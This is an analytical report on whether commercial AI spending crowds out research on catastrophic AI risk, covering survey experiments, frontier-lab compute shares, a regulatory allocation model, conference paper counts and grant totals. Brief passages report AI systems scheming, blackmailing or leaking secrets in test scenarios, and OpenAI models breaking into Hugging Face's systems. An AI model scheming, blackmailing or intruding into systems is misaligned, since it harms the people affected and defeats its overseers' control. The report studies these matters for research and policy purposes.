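Only one of the seven estimates for immediate harms is negative. It is the largest in the table and narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level, but the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. The February result suggests that concern about extreme dangers may even increase concern about ordinary ones. Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

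This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, because participants answered straight after reading. Participants could also give every danger a high rating. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some of them to rank dangers, which forces a choice, but their article gives no effect sizes for the rankings.

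The article also leaves open whether attention to AI's ordinary dangers displaces attention to its extreme ones, which is the more relevant question for tail-risk research. One group in the experiments read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. The article doesn't report the effect on those ratings, but anyone could calculate it from the public data. No other experiment on AI seems to have tested this directly. The Covid-19 studies come closest, since they tested whether an immediate emergency reduces concern about a more distant danger.

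There is some reason to think that ordinary harms from AI attract attention more easily than existential risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk motivated them least, while jobs and the effects on children motivated them most. The study compared the appeal of messages and did not measure whether concern about one danger reduced concern about another. But campaigners who want public support will probably choose messages about jobs and children, and politicians will then hear more about those issues.

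Critics also argue that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms indirectly, by making AI sound powerful and so attracting investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did attract investment, it wouldn't follow that anyone did less about present harms. The claim that the same talk brought in money for safety research is no better supported, since ChatGPT could explain that money too.

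### From public worry to research budgets

Public worry probably has some effect on research funding. *Credible Threat*, an American survey from 2020, found that people who felt more threatened by the coronavirus or by climate change were more likely to support government spending on research to reduce that danger, even after controlling for their politics. If worry about one danger doesn't reduce worry about another, voters may be willing to pay for research on both.

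However, a ministry or grant committee usually has to divide a fixed sum. Suppose a committee can fund only one of two proposals, and scores a study of an AI catastrophe 7.2 out of 10 and a study of AI and employment 7.0. Bad news then makes its members more concerned about both dangers, and the scores rise to 7.4 and 7.5. The committee now funds the employment study instead, although a survey of its members would have shown crowding in, because they also take the danger of catastrophe more seriously than before.

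Officials' time is limited too, so the fall in attention during the pandemic may predict their decisions better than the steady level of worry. Even a brief fall can have lasting effects if it comes when a government is settling a five-year budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of how people come to see AI systems as human, similarly accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the agendas of institutions. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

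Institutions also respond to things that surveys of the public don't measure. The IPCC's reports shifted towards lower temperatures after governments adopted targets, and NASA tried to delay its asteroid telescope in the same year that its spacecraft's collision with Dimorphos was reported around the world. It would be fairly cheap to repeat the headline experiment with people who award grants, and to ask them to split a fixed sum between research on ordinary and extreme dangers. Some should read only about present harms, to test whether these displace attention to the worst case. Funding agencies could also compare the decisions of committees that happened to meet just before a shock such as Covid-19 with those of similar committees that met just after.

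## Safety research inside the companies that build frontier AI

A company that trains frontier models, the most capable of their time, has to divide a limited supply of computer chips, much as a grant committee divides a fixed sum. It can use the chips for serving customers, for capability research (making its models able to do more), or for AI safety research (work meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm). While it is using chips to train its next model, it can't use them to test whether its current one would deceive people. If mainstream funding crowds out tail-risk research anywhere, we would expect it to do so at these companies.

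### Chips, customers and cash

The largest technology companies are spending heavily on data centres. The Signal (2026), a daily AI newsletter, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had record capital spending of $44.9 billion in a single quarter, and that Amazon soon afterwards raised its plan for 2026 to $220 billion. Amazon attributed the increase to memory prices, so the extra spending may not buy much more computing.

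Frontier companies use only part of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the leading developers together probably used less than half.

The accounts of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are a better guide to what frontier research costs. An American company has to file a prospectus called an S-1 before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the computing costs in Anthropic's filing and gives its own estimates for the last two uses.

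| Use of compute | First half of 2025 ($ billion) | First half of 2026 ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3 times |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9 times |
| Total | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8 times |

The share of Anthropic's chips used for training, research and internal work grew from about half to two-thirds while revenue rose fourteenfold, so serving customers has not left research short of chips. But these figures don't separate safety research from capability research, and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

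Anthropic has plenty of money, but chips are scarcer. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, it had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic treats its compute as a single resource that all its activities share, and reports that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more per unit for extra capacity at short notice. In the short run, then, a larger budget mostly raises the price of chips, as it did for scientists in Goolsbee's study of federal research spending.

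Safety researchers use chips that could otherwise be earning money. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute that served paying customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue ($16.29 billion / $2.38 billion). That is an average, and extra capacity might have earned less. Capability research gives up the same sales, but it could lead to a better product to sell the next year.

### Anthropic's 6 per cent

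In September 2026, Anthropic published some figures on safety in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper proposes that AI companies measure how they allocate compute, how much of their research and development AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and running code.

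In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni reports that safety work accounted for about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week, and 12 per cent of the compute used for research that AI carried out. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the week as 13 to 20 July and lists alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), interpretability and evaluation as examples of safety work.

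If we apply the 6 per cent to the estimate for the first half of 2026, safety research received roughly

0.06 × $5.93 billion ≈ $360 million

in half a year. The calculation assumes that the week was typical, though it fell just after the half-year ended. It also assumes that both figures cover the same activities. "Internal use" may include employees who ask Claude to draft emails, which presumably isn't AI research. And $5.93 billion is a lower bound.

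The amount of compute used for safety has almost certainly risen. Anthropic spent about $1.2 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, so safety spending would have reached $360 million only if it made up 30 per cent of that total. There is no evidence that safety's share was ever that high. But without an earlier measurement, nobody outside the company can tell whether the share rose or fell.

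The two percentages also say something about the rest of the research. If the AI-driven work is part of the total and uses a fraction a of the compute, then

12a + r(1 − a) = 6

where r is safety's percentage of everything else. If a is a quarter, r is 4. One likely reason for such a gap is that the largest training runs need a great many chips and count as capability work. In that case the 12 per cent wouldn't mean that automation favours safety, only that the biggest capability expense falls outside the automated work.

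Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, which guards against relabelling capability work as safety. But the figures may still overstate tail-risk research. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes the compute as going to "safety monitoring". Anthropic screens every action of about 30,000 research and engineering agents before they take it. If the 6 per cent includes any of this screening, it includes work that protects the company from day to day but produces no new knowledge. Safety research itself also covers much besides catastrophic alignment failures.

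Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the further caveat that some safety research relies more on people than on chips. A theorist who spends a year on how to detect deception may use almost no compute, so safety's share of researchers, which Anthropic's figures don't cover, could be well above 6 per cent.

### Research that needs a frontier model

The companies' best argument is that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so someone has to build those models before anyone can study the dangers. Outsiders can prompt a finished model, but they usually can't retrain it or watch it develop. Spending on capabilities also produces better research tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment relevant to both points.

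The experiment asked whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This stands in for a problem that people will face if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured success by how much of a gap they could close:

gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The performance gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent of this gap in about a week, and a group of Claude agents recovered 97 per cent. If the weak supervisor scored 60 and the strong model scored 80, those results would correspond to scores of about 65 and 79.

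The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that nine agents worked in parallel and shared their findings in a common forum. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour, which is much less than an AI researcher earns. A company that spends $360 million on safety compute in half a year could pay for 20,000 such projects, but it would also need that many good research questions.

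It probably doesn't. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and problems with a numerical score suit agents particularly well. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells. That failure is a setback for automated safety research, but it supports the argument for working at the frontier, because a researcher with only small models might never have noticed it.

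The same agents speed up capability research, perhaps by more. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the training code for a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. In a poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. If safety and capability researchers gain equally, the amount of safety research rises a great deal, but its share of all research stays the same.

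AI may not speed up safety research as much as it speeds up the development of new models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably because of help from AI. METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. Making code faster is such a task, but deciding whether a model has hidden aims often isn't, because there is no known answer to check against. Automation could therefore crowd in safety research in absolute terms while leaving it further behind the models it is supposed to make safe.

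### Revenue, recruits and imitation

Customers help pay for Anthropic's safety research. The company keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after marketing and partners' fees. Investors have also given it far more than any charity could, because they expected it to become a business. In this sense, the entire safety budget depends on the capability budget. But without Anthropic's capability research, models would also be less dangerous, or at least fewer companies would be building dangerous ones, so less safety research might have been enough.

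Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the company's example also increases safety work elsewhere. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes his explanation. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, the shortage of AI researchers gives them some power over what large companies do.

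Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but doubts some of the messages. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices, and may repeat the praise to others without caring much about the practices themselves. He also argues that competition from Anthropic pushes its rivals to build more powerful models as well as to adopt better practices. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who says more bluntly that a company known for safety makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI.

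Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports the examples he gave to a critic, Nathan Calvin, which include supporting a Californian AI safety law, delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Calvin's counterexamples include $500 billion of compute deals, heavy internal spending on faster AI research, and a revision of the company's safety policy that dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control.

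Almost nothing on either list is safety research. A company can delay a product for safety reasons without giving its safety researchers more computing power, so Amodei's examples are better evidence of caution than of crowding in.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In 2023, OpenAI promised its safety researchers 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, for use over four years in aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

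The words "to date" made the pledge much smaller than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute when it made the promise. It would have owed the project 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If the company was using 500 units a year by the last year, the project's share would be 1 per cent, even though OpenAI had kept its promise.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had lost out to products. He had a grievance, but he also knew how much compute his team had received. NASA similarly admitted in 2022 that it was delaying its asteroid telescope in favour of other missions, but that admission came from the organisation that set the priorities, while Leike spoke for the team that lost out.

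Leike moved to Anthropic and continued similar research there, so the field lost less than OpenAI did. A count of OpenAI's safety staff alone would have exaggerated the damage to the field.

The pledge was a weak earmark because no law required it and OpenAI did not publish ongoing figures for the team's compute use. The people best placed to notice a shortfall worked for the company, and their strongest form of protest was to resign.

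### Which safety questions a company prefers

A company has commercial reasons to fund some safety research. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts, and a bank won't use an agent that might delete its records. Research on whether a model could conceal its aims from its developers is harder to sell, and an alarming result might delay a release. So we expect commercial pressure to change the mix of safety research more than the total amount.

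Anthropic's S-1 somewhat supports this. Mowshowitz reads it as mentioning existential risk only briefly, treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also describes the core business plan as getting AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A prospectus is written for investors, so it may understate what the researchers do. But shareholders who bought on that basis could reasonably object if the company later moved half of its capability compute to safety.

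Publications offer another rough measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. These totals cover all subjects. A Google AI model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a smooth trend for each company.

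The share of Anthropic's posts about safety fell clearly over the period. OpenAI's share rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly from a lower level. The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

Safety's share of posts can fall even as the amount of safety research grows, and Anthropic had more to write about in 2025 than in 2021, when it was newly founded and had no product. The author suggests that the teams behind tools such as Claude Code may simply have become more vocal. The work behind a blog post can also range from an afternoon to several years, but the classifier was given only the title. A post on supervising AI agents, for example, counted as zero if the classifier gave it a 45 per cent chance of being about safety.

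DeepMind's figures aren't comparable with the others, because a research index includes papers that a company wouldn't feature on its front page. But the author also reports that DeepMind safety researchers they know find it harder than others to get resources or permission to publish. This is hearsay, but it identifies a real gap in the method. If a company does research and then withholds it, a count of publications will miss that work, though people outside the company can't benefit from it either.

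### Who should give up the chips?

People usually assume that safety research has to take compute from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, points out that it could come from customers instead. His model starts from the equation

x + s + i = 1

where x, s and i are the shares of compute that go to capability research, safety research and customers. In his starting case the shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent. He assumes that total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 per cent for safety also buys twice as much after six months.

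The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can do the work of programmers and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. A regulator wants more compute for safety research. Taking a chip from customers makes their service worse immediately, but every new capability still arrives on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays each stronger model, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for it, but the company then spends longer with models that are already dangerous. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when capability research is finished.

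The cheaper source therefore depends on how many of the released chips can serve customers. Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of customers' compute, so the first chips matter more than later ones. He looks at a plan in which customers alone have paid for extra safety research. Safety then has 14.8 per cent of the compute and customers have 35.2 per cent, which makes their service 11.5 per cent worse. The improvement they can expect at the end of the period is

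√(share afterwards / 0.352) − 1

| Customers' share afterwards | Improvement in service | Cheaper source of the next unit for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (they get none of the released chips) | 13% | Capability research |
| 63.5% | 34% | Either |
| 95% (they get all of them) | 64% | Customers |

If the improvement is large, delay does a lot of harm, so it is better to take a little more from customers now. In Gan's baseline, the best timing of customer-funded safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the risk starts lower. Using more of the safety compute early, relative to customers' compute, helps because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk.

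Gan says that these are not estimates of the real danger. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which has proposed minimum compute shares for safety research. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and that the danger ends when the period does. With diminishing returns on the other half, doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The model has one company, which obeys the regulator and has no aims of its own.

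Gan applies the model to Anthropic's accounts. In the model, capability research becomes the cheaper source once the research share passes 64 per cent, even if customers can use every released chip. At least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending did not serve paying customers, but that figure includes free users of Claude and the safety research itself. Removing both, using figures from Tom's Hardware for free access and Anthropic's 6 per cent for safety research, leaves about 62 per cent for capability research and internal use. Since the estimate for free access is a maximum, the true share could be anywhere from 62 to 69 per cent, which could put it above or below the cutoff.

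A more basic limitation is that the model takes the growth of compute as given and contains no prices. Customers' payments help buy next year's chips, including those used for safety, so serving fewer customers now may leave the company with less compute to divide later. Including revenue would make taking compute from customers for safety look more expensive and strengthen the companies' case for growth, though Anthropic, with $132 billion in hand, could lose some sales without cancelling a chip order.

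In Gan's model, a company that earmarks fixed shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be loses little by doing so, at least among the possibilities he tested. The exception is when safety work also advances capability, which makes a fixed rule much harder to set well. Gan also cites a proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 per cent is far below that, although it is a share of compute rather than of budget.

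### After the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its training. The pause had little to do with which safety questions looked promising, so it could serve as a test of whether capability research was crowding out safety research. If it was, the pause should have freed chips and people for safety work.

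But pausing capability work doesn't guarantee that safety research gets the freed chips. They could also have gone to customers or to training that the pause didn't cover, or stood idle. Even a complete transfer would not add much if it was short. Suppose a company normally uses 60 per cent of its compute for capability research and 4 per cent for safety, then halts half of its capability research for two weeks and gives safety all the freed chips. Safety's share would rise to 34 per cent for those two weeks, but would average only 6.3 per cent over half a year. Researchers would also struggle to use so many chips at short notice, since experiments take time to design.

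OpenAI seems to have published no figures for compute or staff moved to safety, so it is unknown whether it moved any or, if it did, whether they stayed there. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, the company had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November. Some of the extra safety work may have continued alongside them, but the interruption was evidently brief.

Anthropic's sample week is a better baseline because it came before most of the industry's response to the attack. The company plans to publish its measurements regularly, so a second figure from late 2026 would show whether safety's share had changed. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate a slowdown. Amodei called for one in September so that safety measures could catch up, but Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone. METR's data run to late October and show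 no slowdown, though its main comparison covers whole years and could easily miss a change over a few weeks.

Anyone using these figures will need a way to check them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job their chips run, sort the jobs into capability and other work, and publish each category's share of compute about every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the figures. The company would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capability projects, chosen at random, which would make it riskier to label capability work as something else. In their example of a deliberate slowdown, capability research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of compute and customers receive 51 per cent, so much of the freed compute goes to customers rather than to safety.

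Dean and Larsen think that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. An audit that accurate could detect a large cut in capability research. But if they mean 6 per cent of all compute, the error is larger than Anthropic's entire safety compute, which is about 4 per cent of its total by the estimate above. A company could then halve or double its safety compute without auditors detecting it.

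The definition of capability research could also affect what safety researchers do. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to count too much work as capability research rather than too little, because companies will try to describe their projects in ways that escape the limit. This is sensible if the aim is to slow AI progress, but the limit would then also cover safety research that happens to make models more useful. That research would have to compete with training the next model for a smaller supply of chips, and companies would probably drop some of it. Safety research with no commercial use would gain, because it would be one of the few things researchers could still do with the remaining chips.

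## AI safety research outside the companies

Universities, non-profits and public institutes can study dangers that no company has a commercial reason to study. The AI boom makes the researchers and chips they need more expensive, but it also gives them more capable models to study and gives donors a reason to fund the work.

### A hundredfold increase in papers

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety (work on frontier models and misalignment), truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

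| Year | Safety papers | All other papers | Safety's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold and their share about 25-fold. All other papers rose about fourfold, which gives an elasticity of

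ln(999/9) / ln(10,980/2,692) ≈ 3.4

An elasticity above 1 means that safety gained share. Growth from a base of nine papers will look large, but the elasticity is even higher, about 3.8, when measured from 2022.

Growth before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 offers a rough counterfactual. Safety papers grew by about 36 per cent a year from 2020 to 2022, a rate that would have produced about 160 papers in 2026. Counting from 2019 raises the growth rate to 75 per cent and the projection to about 450. The actual number was more than twice the higher projection, even without NeurIPS. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of mainstream money, because ChatGPT both attracted investors and alarmed researchers. But these figures make it hard to conclude that the boom reduced the total.

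Most of the growth came from people outside the established safety community. The compilers looked for ties to that community by searching the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found ties in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. Papers with no recorded tie rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85 per cent of the increase. The search will have missed some ties. The list also includes companies, but Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together appear on at most about 10 per cent of the safety papers from all years.

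The newcomers were presumably machine-learning researchers already. This fits what Myers found about how hard it is to change subject, since someone who has studied how image classifiers fail needs to learn little to study how chatbots fail. Ordinary research budgets paid for these researchers' training and probably still pay many of their salaries, so mainstream funding seems to have crowded in safety research here much as it did research on tipping points.

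### What the papers study

The classification also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects. The table groups some of them.

| Subject | What researchers try to do | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what goes on inside a model | 657 |
| Adversarial robustness and red-teaming | Find inputs that make a model misbehave, and resist them | 584 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 |
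| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and outputs | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help cause serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watch models for signs of bad behaviour | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | Study whether models hide their aims | 34 |
| Agent foundations | Develop a mathematical theory of idealised agents | 27 |
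| Control | Prevent harm even from a model with bad aims | 9 |
| Model organisms | Build misaligned models on purpose, to study them | 5 |
| Five other subjects | Multi-agent safety (45 papers), policy, biological risk and others | 84 |

Research on scheming, control and model organisms deals most directly with catastrophic misalignment. It accounts for 48 papers, or 2 per cent of the safety papers and about one in 1,160 of all papers. Adding scalable oversight and monitoring brings the total to 265, or 11 per cent of the safety papers. Even that may be too low, because each paper is counted under only one subject, and a study that looks inside a model for signs of deception probably counts as interpretability.

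The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which matter a great deal in this field. In December 2024, for example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported scheming in five of the six frontier models it examined. Preprints on AI safety rose about elevenfold, from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, while conference papers rose 24-fold. The two counts define safety differently, but the gap may mean reviewers at the leading conferences have become more willing to accept safety work.

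The classifier uses only a paper's title and abstract, so its results depend on how researchers describe their work. Nine safety papers in 2019 is surprisingly few, given that the conferences were already publishing plenty of research on inputs that fool a model. Most of that research presumably didn't mention advanced AI. The classifier may well count similar work today as safety research if the abstract opens with a sentence about catastrophic misuse, so some of the growth is probably relabelling.

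### Safetywashing

A more serious kind of relabelling would be to present capability research as safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of this in benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to show that a model has improved. If a model's score on a safety benchmark rises whenever the model becomes more capable, a company can report progress on safety without doing any safety research.

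Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most. This sum, which they used as each model's capability score, captured about 71 per cent of the variation across the tests. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using a correlation that is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

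Two common measures of alignment with human preferences did badly because their scores correlated with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which an AI model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the same work, around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

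These correlations don't show why the scores rose together. The companies with the most capable models may also have put the most effort into making them behave well. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are also easy to criticize, since they mostly measure how useful an answer is and have little to do with catastrophe. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

In the conference data, alignment training is the subject most open to this criticism. Even if all 457 of its papers were really capability research and had all appeared in 2026, that year would still have 542 safety papers, 60 times as many as in 2019, and their share would be 4.5 per cent. So this kind of relabelling could explain a good part of the growth, but not most of it.

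Later studies suggest that "safety" covers too much to be judged as a whole. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks that supposedly measured the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. It is often the only bias test companies report when they release a model.

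The choice of metric also matters. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. On its headline metric, known as F1, scores had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. When Wang and colleagues looked only at how many harmless records each model correctly passed as harmless, the correlation was 0.16. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records. Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

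F1 = (2 × 0.527) / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

which is better than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

Wang and colleagues also measured how well models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, which is closer to catastrophic misalignment. These scores had a correlation of −0.44 with their measure of knowledge across 21 models, so more capable models tended to behave worse. The link is weaker in a larger group of models, and small groups can mislead. An apparent trade-off between two other benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared among 18. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that capability research alone will solve this problem. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, is mildly encouraging about safety work. It reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by more than their general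 improvement would predict.

### One idea absorbed, another abandoned

Safety research can also turn into capability research because it succeeds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. Safety researchers, including Jan Leike, helped develop the method in 2017 as a way to give AI systems aims that are hard to write down. It also made chatbots much more useful, and companies now use it or similar methods to train commercial language models. Preprints on these methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

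Whether company funding of work on human feedback counts as crowding in depends on what the method is for. Companies now pay for far more of this work than safety donors ever could, but they mostly want better products. The method also depends on people telling good answers from bad ones, which becomes harder as models take on work that few people can check. Research on scalable oversight, which tries to deal with that problem, has produced 164 conference papers in eight years.

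Agent foundations, by contrast, lost support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, turned to this work in 2013, hoping to understand how an ideal reasoner would make decisions before anybody built a powerful one. By 2020 it had become clear that the most capable AI would probably come from large neural networks, and donors lost interest in theory that explained little about them. In 2024 MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy.

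The decline in foundational work's share of AI safety research is the best candidate for crowding out in the history of the field, but the evidence is thin. In a history of AI safety compiled in 2026, foundational and strategic work makes up 67 per cent of recorded events from 2005 to 2013 and 6 per cent from 2024 to mid-2026. The first period has only nine events, six of them foundational or strategic. If the 6 per cent applies to the 82 events other than grants in the later period, it represents about five events, so the amount of this work did not clearly shrink even though its share did. The success of neural networks was also a good scientific reason to change direction. If the theory had stopped looking relevant, donors might have dropped it even without a commercial boom.

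Some of the new money is going back to theory. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly known as Open Philanthropy, recently approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

### Grants before and after ChatGPT

The same history lists $764 million in grants for AI safety. It lists investments in safety start-ups separately because investors expect a profit. The figure for 2020–2021 is the total minus the figures for the other periods.

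| Period | Grants listed ($ million) | Average per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | 128 | 21 |
| 2020–2021 | 59 | 29 |
| 2022–2023 | 242 | 121 |
| 2024–mid-2026 | 335 | 134 |

The list is incomplete. Open Philanthropy's yearly totals show $81.7 million for technical safety in 2021 alone, more than the list gives for all donors in 2020 and 2021. In this series, its technical spending peaked that year and fell to about $28 million in 2024, although the two figures were counted differently. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, was therefore spending heavily before ChatGPT's release and may have spent less soon after it.

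Governments account for much of the later growth. They supplied about $339 million of the total, or 44 per cent, nearly all of it since 2023. The largest part, $159 million, is for the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Some of these entries are announced budgets rather than money already spent, and some include model testing for ministers, which isn't always research.

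Listed grants are also a poor guide to the amount of research on a subject. Interpretability has 657 conference papers, more than any other subject, but only about $1 million in listed grants. University budgets, general research grants and companies must have paid for most of those papers.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives much higher figures for the organization's own spending: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. These totals include security and efforts to bring people into the field, which is probably the main reason the 2024 figure is six times the one for technical safety alone.

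The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety programme explains the foundation's increased spending by citing rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, and unprecedented revenue growth at frontier companies, which suggest that very powerful AI may arrive soon. The foundation also expects new donors to enter the field and wants research groups to be large enough to use their money well. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names the OpenAI Foundation and people who become rich when Anthropic goes public as the likely sources of this money.

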